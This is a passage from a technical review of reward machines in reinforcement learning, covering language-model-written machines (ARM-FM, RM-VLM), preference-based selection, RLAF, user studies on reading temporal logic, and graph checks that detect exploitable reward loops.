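| u4 | picks up the ball | u5 (end) | 1.0 |

The penalty for losing a key cancels the reward for picking it up, so the agent gains nothing by dropping it and picking it up again. The last two rows fit together less well, because picking up the ball earns the largest reward, but an agent that walks into the final room first reaches the end state with 0.3 and then gets nothing from the machine for the ball. The detector for the final room is also crude. It tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns, and a comment in the code calls this an example check.

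The machine for another task, KeyCorridor, ends when the agent opens a red door. The language model wrote a detector for reaching the goal beyond the door, but no edge uses it. Because the environment adds its own reward for finishing the task, such gaps matter much less in these experiments than they would if the machine were the only source of reward, as it would be for a task that nobody had programmed.

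Creus Castanyer and colleagues sketch a proof that a machine's extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop through the machine earns a positive total and finishing earns more than anything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the first condition, but the one printed for the robot arm does not. The arm earns 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 for letting go, which returns it to the start. Each round earns 0.2, so fifteen rounds earn 3.0 before discounting, more than the 2.9 for carrying the object straight to its goal.

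Anyone who adds up the rewards around the loop can find this error, which would be much harder to find in a neural reward model. The critic's instructions included checking for exploitable rewards, but the error still reached the published version.

### Results in larger environments

The gridworld experiments used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared DQN plus a reward machine with plain DQN, DQN plus a curiosity bonus for surprising observations, and a language model that chose the actions itself. In the other two environments, the baseline was a standard algorithm that received only the environment's reward. All results are averages over three random seeds.

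| Task | Machine states | With the reward machine | Without it | Human correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey: one key, one door | 4 | higher reward at every grid size | lower reward | none |
| UnlockToUnlock: two locked doors | 6 | near-perfect reward | no progress | added the loss of a key |
| BlockedUnlockPickup: a ball blocks the door | 5 | near-perfect reward | no progress | none |
| KeyCorridor: a key hidden in a side room | 5 | near-perfect reward | no progress | asked for more intermediate rewards |
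| Mining a diamond in a 3D world | 5 | consistently completed the task | little progress | none |
| Five robot-arm tasks | 5 | higher success rate on most tasks | lower success rate on most tasks | rescaled the rewards |

The diamond task takes place in Craftium, a Minecraft-like 3D environment that generates a new world for each episode. The agent has to collect wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond, and the environment rewards only the diamond. The reward machine printed in the paper attaches all four rewards to its first state, although three of the events come later, so the version used in training was presumably different. The robot-arm tasks come from Meta-World, a standard benchmark, and include placing a puck on a shelf and pushing a box with a stick.

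In the two-door task, the agent first learned to collect the machine's rewards. Its success rate on the full task rose sharply only once it could reliably complete all the stages. These intermediate rewards explain much of the advantage in the table. Without them, the agent has almost nothing to learn from, because random exploration almost never opens two locked doors in the right order.

The results are weaker evidence that the finite-state form itself helps. Most of the comparison agents had no intermediate rewards for the task. One exception used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to reward observations that resembled a description of the goal. It made no progress, perhaps because CLIP handles abstract grids and spatial relations poorly. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not test a neural reward model trained on human comparisons or a machine written by an expert. The machines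 are also small, with four to six states, whereas REMAP learned machines with perhaps a dozen. ARM-FM therefore extends reward machines to harder observations and movements, but not to more complicated rewards.

### Many tasks and unseen tasks

XLand-MiniGrid generates gridworld tasks by combining goals and rules, such as a rule that a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns into a red circle. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained single agents on one, three, five and ten of these tasks at once. Only agents with both the machine's rewards and the embeddings kept a high success rate on ten tasks. An agent with only the rewards could learn several tasks but had no information about which stage it was in. The embeddings provided that information, but an agent with only the embeddings received too little reward to learn much.

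ARM-FM also trained an agent on two tasks and then gave it a third that recombined familiar steps, such as picking up a blue key and standing to the right of a blue pyramid. A language model wrote the machine for the new task, and the agent completed it without further training. This shows that such transfer is possible, but a single new task gives little idea of how often it would work.

### How often the machines were right

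People corrected the machines for three of the seven environments or groups of tasks. In the two-door task, the first draft did not allow for the agent dropping a key. (The list of corrections calls this task UnlockPickup, but the machine the paper quotes under that name is the two-door one.) In KeyCorridor, the rewards were too far apart, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for passing through doors or entering new rooms. On the robot-arm tasks, the agent tended to grasp the object without moving it, so a person changed the sizes of the rewards. Nobody corrected the other machines, though a person checked the one for DoorKey.

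The seventh group consists of 1,000 uncorrected machines for XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Several open language models wrote machines and detectors for these tasks, and another language model graded them. The larger models more often wrote fully correct answers. Mistral-Small was better at writing the machine than the detector code. The grader came from the Qwen family, as did one of the strongest generators, so it may have shared some of that model's mistakes.

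*RM-VLM* (November 2026) includes a firmer test, which compares machines written by a language model with an expert's. The model wrote ten machines for each of 12 tasks. Of these 120 machines, 114 gave the same rewards as the expert's on every label sequence, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 were correct. The tasks came with clear descriptions, such as "Open both the drawer and the window", so the test provides little evidence about vague or incomplete ones.

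RM-VLM also removes ARM-FM's dependence on the simulator's records, by using a vision-language model to detect events in images. Its agents trained with the expert's machines. On all 12 tasks, they outperformed agents rewarded according to a vision-language model's judgement of the whole task. A robot arm that had to put a cube in a drawer and open a window succeeded 73% of the time with the reward machine, and at most 2% of the time with either kind of whole-task judgement. This supports dividing a task into stages more directly than the ARM-FM results do, because the alternatives also used a vision-language model. The weakest result was on closing and locking a drawer and window, where agents succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with correct ones.

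### Separating two candidate machines

No machine in ARM-FM or RM-VLM came from preference comparisons, but comparisons could help in choosing between machines that a language model has written. For example, Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the goal of the two-door task as reaching the final room, but the machine gives its largest reward for the ball. A person could settle which goal they want by comparing two trajectories.

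Candidate A is the machine in the table above. In candidate B, entering the final room earns 0.3 but leads to an extra state, where picking up the ball earns 1.0 and ends the task.

| Trajectory | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|
| opens both doors, enters the final room, leaves the ball | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| does the same, then picks up the ball | 0.9 | 1.9 |

If the person never makes mistakes, one answer is enough. Preferring the second trajectory rules out A, and calling the two trajectories equally good rules out B. Most other pairs would be useless. For example, if one agent opens the yellow door and another never finds a key, A gives each trajectory the same score as B does, so the person's answer can't rule out either machine.

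With a fallible person, this pair is less informative. If the only answers are "first" and "second", the Bradley–Terry model gives a 50% chance of choosing the second trajectory under A and 73% under B. Starting from even odds, one answer of "second" raises the probability of B to 59%, and eight in a row raise it to 95%. Even if B predicted the answer with certainty, each answer could only double the odds of B, because A gives either answer a 50% chance.

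A better pair is one that the candidates rank in opposite orders, and the error in the robot-arm machine makes it possible to find one. A second candidate could raise the penalty for letting go of the object from 0.4 to 0.6, so that the loop no longer yields a net gain in reward.

| Trajectory | Total if letting go costs 0.4 | Total if letting go costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| grasps the object and lets go, 30 times | 6.0 | 0 |
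| carries the object to the goal | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The first candidate gives a 4% chance that a person will prefer the second trajectory, which carries the object to the goal, and the corrected machine gives 95%. One answer preferring that trajectory raises the probability of the corrected machine from 50% to 96%, or to 91% if people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed.

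A program can search for such pairs by running both machines on the same events and looking for sequences that they score differently. The two-door candidates have six and seven states, so at most 42 combinations of states can occur. The search should also check that the agent can produce the sequence. Roy and Huang restricted their questions in this way on 16 tasks in four simulated environments. After ten initial labels, their learner needed only 2.5 more labels on average, partly because it could ignore differences between candidates that would never appear in the environment.

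Comparisons would not have replaced all three human corrections. A preference for successful attempts could fix a reward that favours grasping and letting go, and show that dropping a key is a setback. But the problem in KeyCorridor was slow learning, and the first machine may already have ranked complete attempts correctly. People would have to compare partial attempts to show which intermediate steps count as progress.

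### Letting a language model answer the questions

A language model can also take over the teacher's role. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2025) combines a text description with demonstrations to learn an automaton that accepts or rejects sequences. The language model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to membership queries, such as whether a robot may visit a red tile and then a blue one, but never writes the automaton itself.

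They tested the method on the same lava-and-recharging task as Shah and colleagues. In some runs the description left out the rule that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. The learner also had two demonstrations. In one, wind pushes the robot into water, and the robot detours to a drying tile. That detour makes little sense if the robot only has to recharge, so it suggests that the description is missing a rule.

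The learner turns this idea into a score for each candidate automaton D and demonstration ξ:

U(D, ξ) = −log P(ξ | π_D) + λ × size(D)

Here π_D is the policy of an agent trying to satisfy D, and λ sets the penalty for larger automata. The score is low when the automaton is small and makes the demonstration unsurprising. In each round, the learner looks for labels that would lower the score, such as rejecting "water, recharge", and fits a new automaton to those labels and the language model's answers.

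In a 2024 version of the work, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, on an 8×8 grid. Without the model's answers, the learner never matched the score of the true automaton. With enough questions per round, many runs found exactly the right automaton, and others found variants barely distinguishable from it on the demonstrations. The demonstrations were also necessary. Even with all three rules in the description, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton.

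Allowing "unsure" clearly improved the results. When the model had to choose yes or no, it often expressed uncertainty in its reasoning and then made up an answer. Choosing questions on which small candidate automata disagreed worked at least as well as L*. Many of L*'s questions have little bearing on which small automaton is right, but a wrong answer to one can still add unnecessary states.

A person could answer comparisons when the language model is uncertain. Shah and colleagues' learner can already use both labels and comparisons, so the two methods could be combined, although neither group tested this. People would then be needed only for the parts of the task that the description leaves open.

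In 2024, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also asked language models for a complete automaton, and the results looked almost random. The 114 correct machines in RM-VLM suggest that newer models need much less help with the structure of a clearly described task. Demonstrations and comparisons are still useful when the description is incomplete.

### Choosing reward functions by preference

Researchers have already used preferences to choose between rewards written by language models, but those rewards were ordinary program code rather than reward machines. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) did this for a racing game. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the researchers trained an agent on each of five of them. A vision-language model compared every pair of agents, a Bradley–Terry model ranked them, and a person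 commented on the winner before the next round.

The researchers repeated the whole process ten times. Every final agent stayed within limits on collisions and leaving the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward designed by experts. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits.

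Ma and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents. The people agreed with each other on 78.5% of comparisons, and the vision-language model agreed with them on 74.1%. If their errors were independent, people erred on about 12% of comparisons, or less if they interpreted the instruction to show "good sportsmanship" differently from one another.

Choosing a machine from a short list would take few answers, even if 12% of them were wrong. Four questions can separate up to 16 candidate machines if each question rules out half of those remaining. If five people answered each question and the majority decided, all four results would be right about 94% of the time. This would take 20 answers, whereas REMAP can need more than a thousand.

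This calculation assumes that someone chooses the questions well and that the right machine is on the list. The Gran Turismo results raise doubts about both. Ma and colleagues filtered new reward functions by how often they agreed with earlier preferences, before training agents on them. The filter became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences, but each run collected at most 40. Those preferences compared whichever agents the researchers had trained, rather than pairs chosen to separate the new candidates.

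The candidates were also very similar. After Ma and colleagues reweighted the components of the language model's reward functions, the functions correlated almost perfectly with the best of them. Reward machines from a single language model might likewise differ mainly in the sizes of their rewards and all omit the same step, and comparing them with each other would then not reveal the omission.

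One way to get new candidates, described in *ICPL* (2024), is to rank videos of the trained agents and give the language model the best and worst reward functions as examples for writing a new set. The model still has to infer why one video was better, whereas a direct question can reveal the reason. In *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), a program turns a sentence and a demonstration into a formula and prompts the user for missing details, such as how many seconds the robot has. The paper tested this in a gridworld with a simulated user. When a step has been omitted, a short explanation may be more useful than many comparisons. In the two-door task, the language model added the missing transition after a person pointed out that the agent could drop the key.

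## The RLAF method, in which an automaton trains a neural reward

Whereas REMAP and its relatives learn an automaton from comparisons, *RLAF* (Reinforcement Learning from Automaton Feedback; Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) starts with an automaton that a person supplies to describe the task. A program uses the automaton to rank pairs of trajectories, and the method fits a reward function to those rankings. The automaton marks which states count as finished but carries no rewards, so nobody has to decide how much each stage is worth.

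### Ranking trajectories with an automaton

The program gives each trajectory τ a score and prefers the one with the higher score:

score(τ) = w_s × N_s(τ) − w_d × d(τ)

N_s is the number of subgoals the agent completed in the right order, and d is the distance from its last position to the next subgoal. In gridworlds, d counts horizontal and vertical moves and ignores walls. The weight w_s should be much larger than w_d. Here are two attempts at the coffee task, with w_s = 20 and w_d = 1:

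| Trajectory | Subgoals completed | Distance to the next subgoal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) → (3, 6), coffee → (4, 6) | 1 | 2, to the office | 18 |
| (4, 6) → (4, 5) → (4, 4), office | 0 | 3, to the coffee machine | −3 |

The program ranks the first trajectory higher, although the second ends in the office. Raising w_s to 200 would change the first score to 198 but not the ranking. A w_s of 5 would be too low, because an agent holding coffee ten cells from the office would score −5, less than an agent without coffee one cell from the machine (−1). No two cells on OfficeWorld's 12 by 9 grid are more than 19 moves apart, so with any w_s of 20 or more, a completed subgoal always outweighs distance.

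The score does not depend on how long the agent took or on anything the automaton does not track. The two deliveries described earlier would get the same score, even though the agent spills half the coffee in one of them.

A second score uses values from a "teacher", here an agent that has already learned the same task in a simpler environment. For each automaton state q and set of propositions σ, the program averages the teacher's Q-values over all the steps that produced that transition. A new trajectory's score is the sum of these averages over its steps:

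score(τ) = Σ_t Q_dfa(q_t, σ_t)

This version reintroduces handmade rewards because the teacher has to learn from some reward. In the transfer setup, the teacher receives a reward of 1 for each subgoal and -0.1 on other steps.

A plain sum can also favour waiting. Suppose the averages are 6 for getting coffee, 8 for an uneventful step afterwards and 10 for reaching the office. A delivery with two uneventful steps scores 6 + 8 + 8 + 10 = 32, but an agent that gets the coffee and then idles for ten steps scores 6 + 10 × 8 = 86.

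Alinejad and colleagues checked the second score on 200 partial trajectories from one gridworld, Dungeon Quest. They ran the trained policy 50 times from the end of each trajectory. It finished the task 94% of the time after high-scoring trajectories and 73% after the others. The test would not detect the waiting problem, because an agent idling near the goal is still well placed to finish. In another check, scores correlated strongly (0.92) with the number of completed subgoals, but those were combined scores that include that number as a term.

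### Fitting a reward to the rankings

The learned reward r̂ depends on the environment state, the automaton state and the action. Its discounted sum over a trajectory is R̂. For each pair with a preferred trajectory τ_p and a rejected one τ_n, training minimises the margin loss

max(0, m − (R̂(τ_p) − R̂(τ_n)))

With a margin m of 1, the loss is 0.6 when the preferred trajectory leads by 0.4, and zero when it leads by 1 or more. In the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, the size of the lead predicts how often people will agree, and there is no such frequency to predict when the preferences come from a program that always gives the same answer.

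In the one-pass ("static") variant, the method collects trajectories from an agent acting at random, fits the reward once, and then trains a policy on it. Random trajectories rarely reach the later stages of a task, so comparing them provides little information about those stages. If a random trajectory has a 30% chance of completing each successive subgoal, only two or three in 1,000 will complete five. The repeated ("dynamic") variant ranks trajectories from the current policy, refits the reward, trains the policy again, and continues until performance settles. As the policy improves, its trajectories reach later stages.

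### Results in six small environments

| Environment | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Sword Quest | 5×5 grid | gather wood, stone and iron in order, then craft a sword |
| Blind Craftsman | 6×6 grid | alternate between wood and factory to make three tools, then go home |
| Dungeon Quest | 7×7 grid | collect a key, sword and shield, then defeat a dragon |
| Building Bridge | 8×8 grid | get wood and iron in either order, then use the factory |
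| Mountain Car Collection | 20 positions, 5 energy levels | collect three items in order and return to base |
| Warehouse Robotics | 12 variables, 6×8 area | fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, pick up an item, deliver it |

Alinejad and colleagues compared both variants with a handmade reward, a reward machine, simple rewards for automaton transitions, and a logic-based method. The handmade reward gave 3 for each subgoal reached in order and 9 for finishing properly, with penalties for mistakes and for each step. Their main measure was reward per cumulative step. The repeated variant did best in two of the four gridworlds after enough training. In the other two, both variants were competitive and often ahead. Both beat every alternative on the mountain-car and warehouse tasks. In versions of the gridworlds with continuous positions, both beat the handmade reward and the transition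 rewards.

The size of these advantages is hard to judge because the paper presents them as learning curves, without final scores or the number of runs. Each method also trains on a different reward, so the curves are comparable only if all the methods are scored on the same one.

The comparison favours RLAF in other ways too. Only RLAF's score includes the distance to the next subgoal, so the agent can tell whether it is getting closer. The reward machine in the main text gives a reward of 1 for each correct transition and subtracts 0.1 per step, while the appendix lists rewards of 5 for subgoals and 10 for completion. In either version, the agent learns only from the machine state it is in. The replay method, which updates every machine state at once, beat this kind of learner in all the experiments that Toro Icarte and colleagues reported in 2020.

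The logic-based baseline is called LPOPL, after an algorithm from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018). The original learns separate Q-values for each subtask and, as *Exploiting Contextual Structure to Generate Useful Auxiliary Tasks* (2023) explains, updates all of them at every step. The RLAF baseline instead uses potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. The RLAF paper describes a potential Φ that rises towards completion, but its printed formula sets Φ to the number of transitions still needed. With γ = 0.9, moving from five remaining transitions to four would then add −1.4, while standing still would add −0.5. This may be a misprint. If the experiments used the formula, the baseline penalised progress as it happened, which could slow learning even though such shaping leaves the best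 policy unchanged.

These results don't establish the abstract's claim that RLAF is scalable. The mountain-car task has at most 20 × 5 × 8 = 800 combinations of position, energy and collected items. In the warehouse, seven of the twelve variables record the scanner or the robot's progress through the task, so the state already contains most of the history that an automaton is supposed to supply. The warehouse automaton has six states. In a transfer test, agents with a teacher's values learned faster on grids of up to 20×20, but the automaton stayed the same, so the tasks didn't grow with the maps.

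In an appendix, Alinejad and colleagues argue that automaton guidance reduces exploration time from exponential to polynomial in the number of state dimensions. Their proof sketch assumes that reaching each next subgoal needs only polynomially many samples, but reaching subgoals is what makes exploration hard in a large space. They acknowledge that building automata for large environments is difficult and that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of subtasks.

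### The assumptions behind near-optimality

Alinejad and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the learned policy earns within ε of the best possible true return R*. The theorem covers finite environments and makes four assumptions:

1. Whenever the automaton prefers one trajectory, its true return is higher by at least some fixed amount δ₀.
2. The learned reward can represent the same ordering.
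3. After training on enough pairs, the learned return is within ε_r of the true return on most trajectories.
4. Q-learning visits every combination of state and action infinitely often.

The first assumption is stronger than it looks because it rules out using the task's own reward as R*. Both trajectories in the worked example earn 0 in the original coffee task, yet the automaton ranks one above the other. R* must be a return that already gives credit for partial progress in the same order as the score.

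The third assumption is that reward learning has worked, which is the hard part. As with REMAP, comparisons give only the order of the returns, but the assumption requires their correct values. For example, if three trajectories have true returns of 0, 1 and 10, a learned reward that gives them 0, 1 and 2 has no loss at a margin of 1, but it is wrong by 8 on the last. Suppose the agent can then choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 4 under the true returns but 0.8 under the learned ones, so the agent wrongly takes the certain outcome, which is worth 1 under both. Repeating the same comparisons would not correct this error.

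*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem in general and shows that even unlimited error-free comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes involve chance. Noisy answers can contain more information, because if people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the frequency of each answer reveals the difference in reward. In practice this works only for small differences, since with a gap of 9 points people would choose the lower-reward option about once in 8,000 comparisons.

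The limit to "most trajectories" is a further weakness, because a good policy may produce trajectories that were rare in the training data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example in which a policy based on the best-fitting reward misses the best action because the data barely cover it. A pessimistic version, which penalizes poorly covered options, succeeds. The repeated variant of RLAF improves coverage but does not guarantee it.

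### An automaton in place of a human judge

RLAF's clearest advantage is the speed of its comparisons. Two hundred trajectories form 19,900 pairs, which a person would need about 55 hours to compare at ten seconds each, while a program needs almost no time. The program's answers never contradict each other because they all come from one score. The learned reward can also guide the agent between subgoals, whereas a basic reward machine for the coffee task gives no reward until the coffee is delivered.

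This may not require learning a reward. A designer could use the score directly as a potential Φ, which would give a small bonus for each step towards the next subgoal without changing the best policy. The designer would not need to generate comparisons or fit a reward network. Alinejad and colleagues did not test this alternative. The advantage of ranking is that the exact weights don't matter as long as the order is right.

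Automata can also supply comparisons for training language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) asked Llama 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for step-by-step driving instructions and converted each answer into an automaton. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run, counted how many traffic rules each automaton satisfied, and the answer that satisfied more rules was preferred. Training on these comparisons raised the share of satisfied rules from 60% to over 90%. However, counting rules treats them all as equally important, and the improvement was measured on the same kind of rules that produced the comparisons. In robotics, *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) had already used formulas to rank human demonstrations and build rewards from them.

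The main loss is readability. RLAF's learned reward still takes the automaton state as an input, so the stages remain visible, but the reward amounts do not. For a 7×7 grid with five automaton states and four moves, the reward is a list of 980 numbers, and in a continuous environment it is a neural network. A loop that yields net reward, like the one in the robot-arm machine, would be much harder to spot in either. Editing is also harder. To forbid stepping on decorations, a designer changes an edge in a reward machine and retrains the policy. With RLAF, the designer must also generate new comparisons, refit the reward, and check that the change took effect. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argue for keeping rewards inspectable and editable, so that people can audit and patch them separately from the policy.

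The automaton can still help with that check. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward match an expert's. The automaton could take the expert's place and rank thousands of new trajectories, which would reveal where the learned reward departs from the specification. Extracting an automaton from the network, as Weiss and colleagues did, would be another way to look for differences.

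### Adding human comparisons

Once someone has written the automaton and the score, RLAF uses no further human preferences. A neural reward could learn from both the automaton and human comparisons, and it could use details that no proposition covers, such as spilled coffee, provided they appear in its input. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the remaining uncertainty about the reward if each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. Human comparisons would therefore help most between trajectories that the automaton does not rank.

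Human comparisons would be more useful if the automaton ranked trajectories with different numbers of completed subgoals and people were asked only about the rest. If the 200 trajectories were spread evenly over five levels of progress, the automaton would rank 16,000 pairs, and people could compare a sample of the remaining 3,900. If the two sets of answers were simply pooled, 300 human comparisons added to 19,900 automatic ones would make up only 1.5% of the data.

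Human and automatic comparisons also need different losses. A margin loss would push the reward to satisfy every human answer by the same amount, including mistakes and near-ties, so the Bradley–Terry model suits human answers better. The margin for automatic comparisons then has to be set on the Bradley–Terry scale. A margin of 1, for example, would treat an extra subgoal like a difference in reward at which people choose the better trajectory only 73% of the time.

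Finally, someone has to decide whether the automaton or human preferences take precedence when they conflict. In PALS, Fishell and colleagues give precedence to the safety specification. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* uses human comparisons to adjust the weights in a formula while preserving its safety guarantee. Precedence can also vary with the situation. *OHP-RL* (2026), which combines human preferences with an environment reward for robot manipulation, learns when the preferences should count. In its bell-pressing test, a fixed weight of one half gave 76% success, and preference guidance without the environment reward gave 34%. An automaton could supply the task reward in such a system, but if it omitted a necessary step, people's answers could correct the learned reward only where the precedence rule let them override the automaton.

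## Whether people can check a formal specification by reading it

One reason to prefer a reward machine to a learned reward like RLAF's is that a person can read the machine and notice what is wrong with it. Researchers often state this advantage but rarely test it. The best evidence, from experiments with rules written in temporal logic, is discouraging.

### Judging rules for capture the flag

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) begins with a review of papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability. It found 25 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. Three cited research on people to support the claim, and none tested whether anyone besides its authors could interpret a specification.

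They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents that never move. Each map came with a rule in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "reach the flag within 20 steps". Participants had to choose one of three answers:

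- The rule is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases and earned 67 cents per correct answer. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text, or decision trees.

Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%. Most answers about valid rules were correct, but most answers about rules that allowed a loss were wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For example, if a rule only requires the agent to fetch the flag within 20 steps, a plan that goes around a red agent satisfies it and wins. A plan that runs into the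 red agent may satisfy it too, so finding one winning plan doesn't show that the rule is valid.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Complexity had no significant effect either, but the rules were all fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. However, they were just as confident when wrong as when right, and the other participants were only slightly less confident when wrong.

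### Practice, feedback and better tools

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples would help. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules for a similar game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". One group only read the rules. The other two also had to draw routes that obeyed the rule to support each answer: three winning routes for "valid", or one losing route for "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the rule.

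| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Guessing would give 50% accuracy here and 33% in the earlier experiment, so the overall figure of 65% is a smaller improvement than it looks. People also still tended to accept invalid rules after drawing routes. Those who did had usually drawn three routes that obeyed the rule and taken them as proof that it was valid.

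People do better when they only have to judge one example. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, students and researchers decided whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, accuracy was higher than in the capture-the-flag experiment, though these participants already knew temporal logic and had only two answers to choose from. They still found it harder to recognise a sequence that broke the formula than one that satisfied it.

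*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that automatically checks whether two formulas mean the same thing. When a learner picks the wrong translation of an English sentence, the tutor shows a sequence of events that satisfies either the chosen formula or the correct one, but not both. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common mistake was to assume that a condition applies at all times when the formula states it for only one moment. These figures don't measure whether the tutor helps people stop making such mistakes.

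Writing a narrow question may also be easier than checking a whole rule. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface to request clips of an agent's behaviour, and the interface expressed their requests in temporal logic. They generally understood the queries and what they would return. Some had trouble with constraints on what happens between the start and end of a clip, which matters here because a reward machine keeps track of what happens in between.

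### What carries over to reward machines

No user study of reward machines appears to have been published. The experiments above used logical formulas. A state diagram has some advantages over a formula, because it shows the order of the stages directly and a reader can trace one sequence through it. The coffee task's diagram is also much smaller than most of the rules that Hurley and colleagues used, which had 43 to 97 symbols.

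Even a diagram with three states can be hard to read. Felderer and Herrmann (2018), in *Comprehensibility of system models during test design*, gave 84 computing students diagrams of a drinks machine and a cash machine and asked four questions about each diagram. All of the students had studied such diagrams and had just completed a practice exercise. On the state diagrams, they earned 56% of the available points for the drinks machine, which had three states, and 74% for the cash machine, which had five. Scores on flowcharts of the same machines were 66% and 64%. Students' ratings of their own understanding barely correlated with their scores. The diagrams described how a device works and contained no rewards, so the percentages don't transfer directly to reward machines.

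The tendency to accept bad rules probably carries over to reward machines, because auditing one has the same logical form as the capture-the-flag task. The auditor has to ask whether any sequence earns a reward it shouldn't, and a diagram that rewards the intended route looks correct until someone thinks of another route it rewards. In ARM-FM, for example, a person adjusted the robot-arm rewards, but the published machine still rewarded repeatedly grasping and dropping the object. An auditor of rewards also has to consider what a trained agent would do to collect them.

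### Letting a program search the machine

Auditing need not mean reading. A reward machine is finite, so a program can examine all of it. Suppose a designer wants to reward one coffee delivery but writes a machine that pays again on every return to the office:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0: no coffee yet | coffee | u1 | 0 |
| u1: has coffee, outside the office | office | u2 | 1 |
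| u2: in the office | anything except office | u1 | 0 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. Each row looks reasonable, but the last one mistakenly leads back to u1, as though the agent still had the coffee after delivering it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that keeps stepping out of the office and back in gets a discounted return of about 50, counted from the first delivery, whereas the intended machine would give it 1.

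A graph search finds this fault in three steps:

1. Start at u0 and mark every state that some sequence of events can reach. Here that is all three.
2. Group together states that can reach each other. u1 and u2 form a group, while u0 is on its own because no edge leads back to it.
3. Look for an edge with a positive reward inside a group. The edge from u1 to u2 pays 1, and the machine can return from u2 to u1, so the agent can collect this reward without limit.

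If some edges carry penalties, the program has to add up the rewards around each loop. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding paths through a graph, can find a loop with a positive total without listing every loop. It would have detected the loop in the robot-arm machine.

A flagged loop may be intentional, such as an endless patrol of four rooms that is supposed to give a reward on every round, so a person still has to decide whether it is a mistake. The loop may also be impossible in practice, for instance if the office door locks behind the agent. When the environment is small and known, the program can instead search combinations of position and machine state. For this machine in OfficeWorld, there are at most 108 × 3 = 324 combinations.

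### Finding where two versions differ

Running two reward machines on the same events can reveal differences between two drafts by a language model, or between the versions before and after an edit. An equivalence check does this systematically. It tries all sequences of one event, then two, then three, skipping any sequence that leads to a pair of states it has already seen. It stops at the first event for which the rewards differ.

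In the intended coffee machine, a delivery leads from u1 to the final state uA, which pays nothing more. Comparing this with the faulty version gives:

| Event | Intended machine | Reward | Faulty machine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | u0 → u1 | 0 | u0 → u1 | 0 |
| office | u1 → uA | 1 | u1 → u2 | 1 |
| none | uA → uA | 0 | u2 → u1 | 0 |
| office | uA → uA | 0 | u1 → u2 | 1 |

The check needs to examine only four of the nine possible pairs of states to find this sequence, and no shorter sequence separates the two machines. The only other sequence of the same length that separates them is coffee, office, coffee, office. It might make the designer reconsider, because a second cup of coffee could deserve a second reward.

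If the program runs out of new pairs without finding a difference, the machines give the same rewards on every possible sequence. The check is also feasible for machines too large for anyone to read. Two machines with 1,024 states each, enough to track ten checkpoints in any order, have about a million pairs. With 11 possible events, the program examines at most about 11.5 million transitions. The sequence it returns is also short, with at most 19 events for two ten-state machines.

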